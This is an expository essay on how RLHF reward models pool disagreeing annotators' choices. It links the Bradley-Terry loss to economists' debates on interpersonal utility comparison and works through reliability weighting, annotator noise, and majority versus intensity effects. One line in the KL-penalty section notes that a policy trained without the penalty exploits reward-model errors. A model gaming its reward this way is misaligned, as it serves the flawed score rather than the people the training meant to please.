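# How pooled reward models compare and weight the people who judge for them

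## Reward models and comparisons of utility between people

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a single number to each response to a prompt. Developers use it to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called annotators compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict which one they choose, and further training steers the language model toward responses with a high predicted reward. Annotators do not always agree, but the usual reward model pools their choices as though one person had made them. The number it gives a disputed response therefore determines how much one annotator's preference counts against another's. Economists and philosophers have long debated whether anyone can weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and the distinctions economists drew in that debate apply directly to reward models.

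Suppose a user asks for a short eulogy for a grandfather, and the model writes two drafts. Draft A includes a joke about the grandfather's temper, and draft B leaves it out. One annotator, Ana, chooses A because she finds it a little livelier, though she would be content with either. Another, Ben, chooses B because he finds the joke cruel and would hate to hear it at a funeral. The reward model has to give each draft one number, so it will score A higher, B higher, or both the same. Each of these outcomes, including a tie, implies a judgment about how Ana's mild liking compares with Ben's strong dislike.

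### From choices to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes a standard pipeline with three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and train the reward model on them. The reward model is often a language model whose final output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to raise the reward of what the fine-tuned model writes. The survey's running example of a comparison is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking, and the annotator chose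 this answer. That question has a correct answer, unlike the choice between the two eulogies, but both comparisons go into the training data in the same form.

The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The model assumes that an annotator chooses A over B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

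The logistic function, σ, turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if A leads by 1, the annotator has a 73% chance of choosing A. The formula can describe an annotator who perceives the worth of each response with some random error and picks whichever seems better at that moment. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this formula follows exactly if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve. Other error curves would give other formulas.

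Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each record holds a prompt x, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻, and the training minimises the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

Suppose the model currently gives A a reward 1 higher than B's. Ana's choice of A then adds 0.31 to the loss, and Ben's choice of B, which the model rated less likely, adds 1.31, for a total of 1.63. The total falls as the rewards move closer together and is lowest when they are equal, where each choice adds 0.69 and the sum is 1.39. The fitted model therefore gives A and B equal rewards. If seven of ten annotators had chosen B, the best gap would be log(7/3), or 0.85, in B's favour.

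Ben's distress doesn't affect this calculation, because his record looks the same as Ana's with the two drafts swapped. According to Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, some interfaces ask how strong a preference is (Anthropic used an eight-point scale for its early Claude models), but almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss.

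The loss also has no index for the annotator. The subscript i that Liu and colleagues attach to the data counts comparisons. The same choices therefore give the same reward model whether Ana made all of them or a thousand strangers did. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumption as interchangeable annotators, meaning that the method treats conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared judgement. They add that the approach has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also aggregates people's choices implicitly.

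The loss contains only differences between rewards, so the data determine the rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to every reward changes no predicted probability. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. A reward of 2 for a eulogy and 1 for a recipe therefore does not mean that the eulogy was better written or that it pleased anyone more. Liu and colleagues advise either fixing the constant by convention or interpreting the rewards only in terms of the comparisons and rankings they imply.

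The last stage turns rewards into behaviour. Call the language model in training the policy π: for each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and the KL coefficient, λ, sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the policy tends to produce responses that exploit errors in the reward model. If training found the exact optimum, each response's probability would be proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ). A constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels out here too.

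The size of λ strongly affects how often the policy writes a disputed response. In the earlier example, ten annotators split seven to three for draft B, a reward gap of 0.85. If the starting model was equally likely to write either draft, the optimal policy at λ = 1 writes B 2.3 times as often as A, which matches the split. At λ = 0.1 it writes B about 4,800 times as often, so it almost never writes the joke that three annotators liked, even though the reward model recorded their share accurately. Halpern and colleagues argue more generally that a weak penalty can magnify small errors of aggregation in the reward.

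### Adding up utilities

Adding up the annotators' utilities for each draft of the eulogy can settle which draft is better, but only if there is a reason to prefer one unit of utility to another. Let u_i be annotator i's utility, a number for how good that person considers a response. Suppose Ana's utilities are 3 for A and 2 for B, and Ben's are 1 for A and 5 for B. The totals are 4 for A and 7 for B, so B wins. If Ana's utilities are multiplied by ten, to 30 and 20, the totals become 31 for A and 25 for B, and A wins. The multiplication changes only the unit of Ana's utilities, so she still prefers A and would make all the same choices.

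The economist Lionel Robbins doubted that science could compare different people's satisfaction. In his essay on the nature and significance of economic science, Robbins (1932) wrote that if two observers dispute whether a man prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask him or watch what he buys. If they dispute whether a man with £1,000 a year gets more satisfaction from his income than a man with £2,000, asking is useless, because each man may claim the greater satisfaction. Blood tests would not measure satisfaction either. Robbins also imagined a visitor who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. He wrote that we might find the claim hateful, but we could not prove it wrong or prove our own view right. He considered such comparisons normative, with "no place in pure science".

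Robbins criticized a popular argument for redistribution, which holds that a pound means less to the rich than to the poor, so moving it from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. He did not object to treating people as equally capable of satisfaction. He thought the assumption convenient, and he firmly believed that modern societies which assume anything else are unstable, but he refused to call it a finding. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his later comment on the economist Roy Harrod, called the practical implications of their differences "very slender". That is easy to accept where a legislature openly adopts the convention, but a pooled reward model has a convention built in through its loss function, usually without anyone having argued for it.

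In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow examined whether individual preferences can be combined without comparing utility between people. He assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense that matters for welfare, so each person's ranking of the options contains all the relevant information about them. He then looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one social ranking. Under this rule, an option's rise in people's rankings must not lower it in the social ranking, no result may be fixed in advance, and no one person may dictate the outcome. The rule must also satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the social choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are three or more options.

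The case of two people shows where the problem comes from. Ana and Ben disagree about drafts A and B. If the rule let Ana prevail on this pair, Arrow's conditions would make her prevail on every pair, and she would be a dictator. The same is true of Ben. The rule must therefore treat opposed preferences as a tie, as the reward model did with one choice from each of them. Suppose there is a third draft, C, and Ana ranks the drafts A, C, B while Ben ranks them B, A, C. Both prefer A to C, so A must rank above C. They disagree about C and B, so those two tie, which puts A above B. This contradicts the tie between A and B that their disagreement requires.

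Arrow's reading was that the wide range of rankings and the independence condition together rule out comparisons of utility between people, whether made directly or by way of other options. He illustrates the indirect kind with the points system that clubs use in elections, where a first choice among four candidates earns four points, a second choice three, and so on. Suppose two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with ten points to z's eight. If y is removed, x and z tie, even though every voter ranks y below x. The points system had used the number of candidates ranked between two others to measure how much more a voter liked one than the other. A pooled reward model with many responses does something similar, since in the idealised case it ranks them by their average win rate. It avoids Arrow's contradiction by giving up independence.

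### Harsanyi's case for the sum

John Harsanyi, by contrast, defended both comparing and adding people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare had argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. By the time Harsanyi published *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* in 1955, criticism from economists in the tradition of Pareto had discredited the naive sum, and Abram Bergson had proposed replacing it with whatever function of social conditions one's values recommended.

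Harsanyi's theorem brings back the sum by way of gambles. It assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which make the person act as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. It assumes the same of an observer who ranks outcomes for society, and it requires the observer to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. The observer's utility W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

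$$W = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + \dots + a_n u_n + \text{constant}.$$

The indifference requirement means that W can depend only on the list of individual utilities. A fair coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their two utilities, and it gives the observer the average of the two values of W. W must therefore always turn averages into averages, so it has to be linear.

The theorem gives the form of the rule but leaves the weights open. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten doesn't change how the observer ranks the eulogy drafts, so somebody must still decide what one unit of Ana's utility is worth in units of Ben's. The theorem's premises are also disputed. Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls objected that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities record people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi (2008) reports and rejects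 this objection in the dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Lambert thinks that annotators satisfy essentially none of the axioms. Their preferences shift during and after labelling, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular when the material is complex.

Harsanyi's entry is more practical than Robbins about where the weights might come from. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert usually has some idea which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi explains this ability by supposing that psychological laws, the same for everyone, connect a person's circumstances and character to their utility. We know these laws poorly, so we make mistakes, especially about people whose backgrounds are far from our own, but he denies that this makes the judgements meaningless. He concedes that one class of case is hard, and gives the example of people who admire a very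 esoteric kind of abstract art. An outsider may have no way to tell whether they deeply enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. Harsanyi thought that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. Disputes between annotators over tone, humour or religion look closer to the abstract art than to bread and illness, so his reassurance only partly applies to reward models.

### Differences and levels

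Utility can be partly comparable between people. Sen (1970) observed in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that the literature had dealt almost entirely with full comparability or none, and analyzed the cases in between. A comparison of differences concerns how much people gain or lose, as when Ben gains more from the switch to draft B than Ana loses. A comparison of levels concerns how well off they are, as when Ben is worse off than Ana under draft A. A method may need either kind of comparison without the other.

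The eulogy example shows the difference between comparing people's utility levels and comparing their utility differences. Under draft A, Ana's utility is 3 and Ben's is 1. Under draft B, Ana's is 2 and Ben's is 5. B has the higher sum, 7 to 4. Maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, also selects B, because the lowest utility is 2 under B and 1 under A. If 10 is added to both of Ben's utilities, B's sum is still higher by 3, since a constant does not alter anyone's gains. But Ana is now the worst-off person under either draft, and she does better under A, so maximin selects A. Utilitarian sums therefore require only that utility differences be comparable between people, while maximin requires only that levels be comparable.

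Sen makes this exact by asking which changes to the utility numbers preserve the information in them. A statement about utilities has meaning only if none of these changes affects whether it is true. The table follows the version in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) and shows the rules that each kind of information can support.

| What the utilities tell us | Changes that lose no information | What one can do with them |
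|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | Arrow's setting: no sum, no maximin |
| Each person's ranking and differences, with no comparison between people | A constant and a positive multiplier for each person | Describe each person's choices among gambles |
| Differences between people | A constant for each person, one multiplier for all | Sums and averages |
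| Levels between people | One order-preserving change for all | Maximin |
| Differences and levels | One constant and one multiplier for all | Sums, averages and maximin |

The first two rows of the table allow Ana's utilities to be multiplied by ten, and the other three do not. Comparing sums does not always require an exact rate of exchange between people's utilities. On the original numbers, Ana loses 1 by the switch to B and Ben gains 4, so B has the larger sum as long as a unit of Ana's utility counts for less than four of Ben's. Someone who would accept any rate between one half and two can therefore choose B with confidence. Sen's partial comparability builds on this observation. It suits reward modelling because rough bounds on people's units are far easier to defend than precise figures.

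Sen's later lecture *On Weights and Measures* (1977) described conditions on social judgements as rules that make certain information inadmissible. The Bradley-Terry loss can be read in the same way. It excludes how strongly annotators said they preferred a response, because graded answers are reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and it excludes who they were, because the annotator's index is left out. The comparisons also contain no information about levels of utility. A pairwise choice depends on the difference in utility between two responses for the person choosing, so adding 10 to Ben's utility from every response would not change any record. Developers who want to protect the worst-off annotator therefore cannot identify that person from these comparisons alone.

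The pooled model does compare differences in utility between people. Fitting one r to everybody with one σ presumes that a given difference in utility makes every annotator equally likely to choose the better response. This puts the model in the third row of the table, with a constant for each person and a single multiplier for all. List gives some reason not to dismiss this presumption. He agrees with Robbins that evidence leaves comparisons between people underdetermined, but it also leaves translation between languages underdetermined, and people still translate. He thinks one non-arbitrary solution is to posit a fixed connection between utility and something observable. One convention for a common scale would set everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. The pooled model instead sets the scale by how consistently each person chooses.

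Whether that connection holds is partly an empirical question, and it can fail if annotators differ in how reliably their choices follow their utilities. If decisiveness η_i measures this reliability, annotator i chooses A with probability σ(η_i[u_i(A) − u_i(B)]). Ana chooses A 73% of the time if her utility difference is 1 and η = 1, and also if the difference is 10 and η = 0.1. Her choices between the two drafts are equally likely in both cases, so an annotator who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly when tired can leave the same record as one who cares little but chooses carefully.

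## Deciding whether annotators are giving evidence or casting votes

Whether a developer should give less weight to an annotator who keeps disagreeing with the others depends on what the annotators are there to do. Reducing the weight probably improves the reward model if they are looking for a correct answer, but if they are saying what they like, it discards a preference that the developer paid to collect.

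### Three roles for annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply evidence about something the designers want to find out, or hold authority over the outcome. In the third role, their choice counts because of who they are, whether or not it matches an independent standard.

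If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the developer should recruit people who decide as the designers would, test them on examples the designers have already answered, and overrule them when they get one wrong. Disagreement is then mostly error, and a single majority label per comparison is usually enough. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators.

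Annotators can give evidence about facts or about people. To learn whether a stated medicine dose is correct, a developer needs annotators with medical knowledge, and agreement among them suggests that the answer is right. A majority label is also defensible in this case, because the majority of a large group of independent judges is very likely to be right if each judge is right more often than not. To learn whether a community finds a joke offensive, the developer needs a representative sample of that community. If 30% of the sample objects, that percentage is the result, and a majority label would discard it.

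Authority also calls for a random, representative sample, which Coyne compares to a small legislature. Only the group as a whole has authority, and the company must agree to be bound by its decision. He considers agreement scores and answer keys inappropriate here, since there is no answer for the annotators to converge on. Majority rule is a natural default, but he thinks choosing a rule needs a further argument about fairness, which may favour giving extra weight to a minority group.

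Coyne argues that one pipeline cannot combine extension with authority, because screening people for agreement with the designers removes the independence on which their authority depends. He recommends a separate pipeline for each quality, with designers deciding on tone, experts checking doses, a community sample judging offensiveness, and a representative body deciding whether the model should take sides in a political controversy. Someone must still weigh these qualities against each other, and he leaves that question open. Instructions often leave the annotators' role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which does not specify whether they should apply company policy, their own conscience or the standards of their community. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

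### Weighting by reliability

If each comparison has one true answer, pooling is a form of estimation, and better judges should count for more. Suppose one of two answers about a medicine dose is correct, and annotator i picks the correct one with probability p_i. If both answers are equally likely at the start and the annotators err independently, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by p_i/(1 − p_i). A choice by someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, while a choice by someone who guesses at random leaves them unchanged.

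The statisticians Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate these probabilities without an answer key. Their method makes a provisional guess at the true answers, estimates each person's error rates against that guess, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the numbers settle. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe two ways of building the same idea into the Bradley-Terry model. Crowd-BT supposes that annotator i reports a comparison the right way round with probability q_i and reverses it otherwise:

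$$P_i(A \succ B) = q_i\,\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + (1-q_i)\,\sigma\big(r(B)-r(A)\big).$$

The heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model gives each annotator a multiplier instead:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\eta_i\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big).$$

Here η_i multiplies the shared reward r, not the annotator's own utility u_i, so it measures how closely the annotator's choices follow the pooled reward. An annotator who is very decisive but has unusual tastes gets a low or negative η_i.

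On questions with known answers, reliability models help, though only a little when the data are already clean. In one data set, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgements of which of two people in photographs was older. The data set's creators had already removed workers who failed easy questions. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, and the best reliability model put 79.21%. On a smaller set, where people judged which of two passages was harder to read, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 70.0%. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the photograph data, up to 44% of the workers, the ordinary model became substantially less accurate, while the reliability models declined much less.

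### One data set, two readings

Five annotators each compare the same ten pairs of responses, with the responses in each pair labelled A and B. The last column gives each annotator's best-fitting η_i, assuming that the reward gap between B and A is the same in every pair and that the most reliable annotators have η = 1.

| Annotator | Chose A | Chose B | Fitted η_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 9 | 1 |
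| Cara | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Ana | 8 | 2 | −0.63 |
| Eli | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the responses are answers about medicine doses, and a pharmacist later confirms that B was correct every time. Ben, Cara and Dev are good judges, Eli is guessing, and Ana is probably misreading a unit. On an eleventh pair, Ben and Cara choose one answer while Dev, Ana and Eli choose the other. A simple majority would favour the second answer by three to two. Weighting the choices by each annotator's record works as it should here, giving odds of 36 to 1 in favour of the answer that Ben and Cara chose. Ben and Cara each contribute a factor of 9, Dev's choice cancels one of those factors, and Ana is wrong so often that her choice multiplies the odds against her own answer by 4.

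Suppose instead that the responses are eulogies, and A includes a joke while B does not. The ordinary pooled fit counts 34 of the 50 choices for B and sets the reward gap at log(34/16), or 0.75. The reliability fit sets it at log 9, or 2.20. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often and λ = 1, the optimal policy includes the joke 32% of the time under the pooled fit and 10% under the reliability fit. The reliability fit now treats Ana's eight choices for the joke as evidence against it. If the developer forbids negative values, her η becomes 0, so her choices have no effect, and the gap stays at 2.20.

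The fifty records fit equally well with a different account, in which Ana follows her own utilities as faithfully as Ben follows his and simply likes the jokes. They also fit a reward gap of −2.20, with Ana reliable and Ben, Cara and Dev choosing backwards. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) explains how training settles on one sign. The method learns a positive or negative trust value for each source of feedback. Early in training every source influences the reward equally, so the reward shifts towards the majority's preferences, and trust in the opposing side then turns negative. In synthetic experiments, the method found the correct direction in about 99% of the settings where reliable sources were the majority. This could be checked because the experiments had a true reward, which a dispute about jokes lacks. The literature calls a person with negative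 η an adversarial worker, but that term would not suit Ana if she simply likes the jokes. The paper also lists existing methods that weight language-model feedback by inferred reliability, including one that looks for a latent consensus.

Whole groups can lose influence in the same way. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, split them 80/20 into a majority and a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid-Skene and similar methods still recovered the majority's opinion accurately but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's. The disagreement also distorted the estimates of individual annotators' competence. The estimates from MACE, a widely used method, had a correlation of only 0.58 with the true values.

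Ivey and colleagues propose giving each group its own true answers while still estimating how often each person answers at random. This raised the correlation to 0.81. But the developer has to know or guess the groups and needs enough labels from each. Five labels per item recovered the opinions of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, but a 10% minority needed more than fifteen for the same accuracy. The method would not help Ana unless her group had other members, because it still treats disagreement within a group as error.

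*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) suggests that when annotators disagree because their values differ, developers should choose an aggregation method by the fairness and consensus conditions it satisfies. Developers can still exclude people who click at random, but they need a test that doesn't count disagreement with the majority as a fault.

### Telling noise from difference

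The most direct test is to show the same person the same pair again. Eli's even split could mean that he chose at random, or that he liked the joke in five of the eulogies and not in the other five. If he makes the same choices on the same ten pairs next week, he wasn't choosing at random.

Agreement between people provides the comparison. For one pair, let p_i now be annotator i's chance of choosing B. That person repeats a choice with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)², and two different people agree with probability p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j). Averaging over everybody gives

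$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

The annotators would agree with each other as often as with themselves if they were interchangeable. If the shares in the table were each person's probabilities on every pair, the annotators would agree with themselves 73% of the time and with each other 52%. Differences in carefulness also widen this gap, so it helps to look at individuals. Ana would repeat her own choice 68% of the time but agree with Ben only 26% of the time, which suggests a different preference. For Eli, both figures would be 50%, which suggests noise.

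Few preference data sets contain the repeats that this calculation needs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The 59% comes from only 29 comparisons, too few to rule out random choice. Repeats of other kinds of judgement give a rough idea of how consistent people can be. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated them again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases. Reversing the order would also be useful in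 preference tests, because otherwise someone who always picks the response on the left would look perfectly consistent.

Figures for agreement between people are much easier to find. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical upper bound for a model trained on the labels. That is right only if the disagreement is noise. If the experts differed consistently, a model given each expert's identity could do better. The 71.4% also can't be compared directly with the 68% above, because the people and tasks were different.

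Disagreement in that study also varied by topic. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. Perhaps experts' tastes differ more in the arts, or perhaps each expert is less sure of their own judgment there. Only asking the same experts to rate the same items again could separate these explanations. Disagreement that follows age or education is stronger evidence of real differences between people, because random clicking would not produce that pattern. When Ivey and colleagues trained models on real ratings from different demographic groups, separate labels for each group improved predictions of what people found polite but made no significant difference to predictions of what they found offensive. Many of the offensiveness examples were highly subjective, so the absence of a group pattern does not mean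 that the disagreement was noise.

A developer can also read the disputed pairs to see why annotators disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found opposed preferences, at least some of them more than slight, in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref data set and 24% in HelpSteer2. They examined a sample of these disputes for likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. Answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disputes respectively, an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators again, so they could not tell a lasting taste for short answers from a passing one. Under Coyne's scheme, a company could also decide for itself how long answers should be, even where tastes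 really differ.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, object that both readings assume annotations reflect genuine preferences. Surveys have shown since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. On this view, some annotations are neither evidence nor votes, and a developer should identify those before deciding how to combine annotations.

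Their evidence comes from two data sets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a person's ratings of near-identical material differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the figure was 36%. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had rated an identical response inconsistently. They judged that 25 reflected no attitude, 14 a preference constructed on the spot, and only one a genuine but unsettled preference.

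These 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so the proportions can't be generalized to all annotations. Ratings are also harder to keep steady than choices. Someone who gives a response 87 one day and 54 another may prefer it to the alternative on both days, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be a more direct task. A preference constructed on the spot can still be informative. If a person chooses A in 75% of contexts, a Bradley-Terry model can record that as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, but point out that a noise model does not distinguish this person from one with no preference, or from one whose choices depend on the wording. Repeating questions is also not enough to detect when annotators disagree because each consistently interprets "helpful" differently, for example as informative or as comforting. Clearer instructions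 might remove that disagreement, but a different aggregation rule would only hide it.

Removing inconsistent annotators has its own risks. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest, and filtering out the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the verdicts towards leniency. But part of the pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter could favour severe raters over sincere, lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering produces better reward models, and they suggest starting with a small set of repeated items. A developer who does this should also check whether the excluded people tend to be lenient or severe, especially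 if the annotators are supposed to be voting.

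## How a pooled model trades head counts against strength of preference

Even if every annotator's vote reflects a real preference, the pooled fit still has to weigh Ana's mild liking for the joke against Ben's strong dislike of it. It does this by a fixed rule, which is easy to derive for two responses. When preferences are weak, the rule adds up their strength, and when preferences are strong, it counts how many annotators favor each response.

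### The gap between two responses

Let d_i be annotator i's utility difference between responses A and B, multiplied by that person's decisiveness:

$$d_i = \eta_i\,[u_i(A) - u_i(B)].$$

Annotator i chooses A with probability σ(d_i). If a large number of annotators judge the pair equally often, A's win rate p settles at the average of their probabilities. Write g for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss per comparison is −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g)), and its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(g) equals p, which gives

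$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(d_i).$$

So the fit averages people's choice probabilities and then converts that average back into a reward. If everyone had the same d, the conversion would return that d. When people differ, the result may match nobody's utilities, so Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the person it describes a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

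Near zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, σ(d) ≈ 1/2 + d/4. The win rate is then about 1/2 plus a quarter of the average d. Converting the win rate back to a reward gap multiplies its difference from 1/2 by about four, so the reward gap is close to the average d. If everyone has the same η, the pooled reward tracks average utility. Far from zero, the curve is flat. Someone with a large positive d chooses A almost every time and someone with a large negative d almost never does, so the win rate approaches the share of people who prefer A.

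The table shows how far one annotator's choices lift A above an even split.

| d_i | Chance of choosing A | Points above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 49.3 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 50.0 |

Nobody can contribute more than 50 points, so twenty people who prefer A by 0.1 are enough to balance one person who prefers B, however strongly that person feels. If the fit added up utilities instead, one person who preferred B by 10 would balance a hundred of them.

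Gölz and colleagues trace the problem to choice probabilities that don't rise in a straight line with utility. They point to an earlier result about a simpler kind of vote, in which each person votes for an option with a probability equal to their utility for it. The vote totals then give an unbiased estimate of total utility, even though nobody records who voted for what. Pooling people's choices therefore doesn't by itself lose the average utility.

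### Majorities that care less

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A by 0.1 and 30% prefer B by 0.5, all with η = 1. The average utility difference is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.08, in favour of B. The larger group chooses A 52.5% of the time and the smaller group 37.8% of the time, which gives A a win rate of 48.1% and a reward gap of −0.077. B wins by almost exactly its lead in average utility. A would have won a head count by seven to three, so strength of preference decided the outcome, which is known as the intensity effect.

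If all the utilities are ten times as large, the larger group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the smaller group 0.7% of the time. A's win rate rises to 51.4% and the gap to +0.055. A now wins, although B's average utility is 0.8 higher. This is the majority effect, in which the larger group prevails although the smaller group has more at stake.

| Utilities multiplied by | Average utility difference | A's win rate | Reward gap |
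|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08 | 48.1% | −0.077 |
| 5 | −0.40 | 45.8% | −0.166 |
| 10 | −0.80 | 51.4% | +0.055 |
| 100 | −8.00 | 70.0% | +0.847 |

The result flips when the multiplier reaches about 8.9. By then the smaller group chooses B almost every time, so stronger feelings can hardly change its choices. The larger group's choices can still become much more consistent, which helps A.

The third row also describes annotators who keep their original utilities but have η = 10, because each d_i is the same. If a developer replaces tired annotators with alert ones who hold the same preferences, the data improve by any ordinary standard, but the reward switches from favoring B to favoring A, the response with the lower average utility.

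*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that a pooled fit can favour a majority's choice however strongly the minority opposes it. In the paper's example, a fraction α of users prefer an option by 1 and the rest oppose it by M. If α is more than about 68%, the pooled fit favours the option however large M becomes. With α = 0.7, as in the rescaled case above (where M = 5), average utility turns against the option once M exceeds 7/3. Beyond that point, the harm grows linearly with M while the option's fitted reward barely changes.

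*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The company asks them, among other things, whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gains slightly, but students who needed the information to work out how to afford college lose a great deal. Income is an example of hidden context, meaning something that affects the judgements but isn't an input to the reward model.

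The mathematical model in that paper assumes that people always choose the response with the higher utility for them. If 80% of the students have high incomes and prefer other content, that content gets 80% of the choices and its reward is higher by log 4, or 1.39, however much the remaining 20% value the grant information. Noisy choices could change the outcome. Suppose high-income students prefer other content by 0.2 and low-income students prefer the grant information by 2. With η = 1, other content gets only 46% of the choices, so the grant information gets the higher reward, and it also has the higher average utility. With η = 10, which makes choices less noisy, other content gets 70% of the choices and its reward is higher by 0.87.

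Which of these is more realistic depends on how hard the choice is, and difficulty has little to do with the stakes. A wealthy student loses almost nothing by reading a paragraph about the grant. But the student can see at a glance that the paragraph is irrelevant, and may reject it nearly every time. In the pooled fit, this consistency would count as a strong preference.

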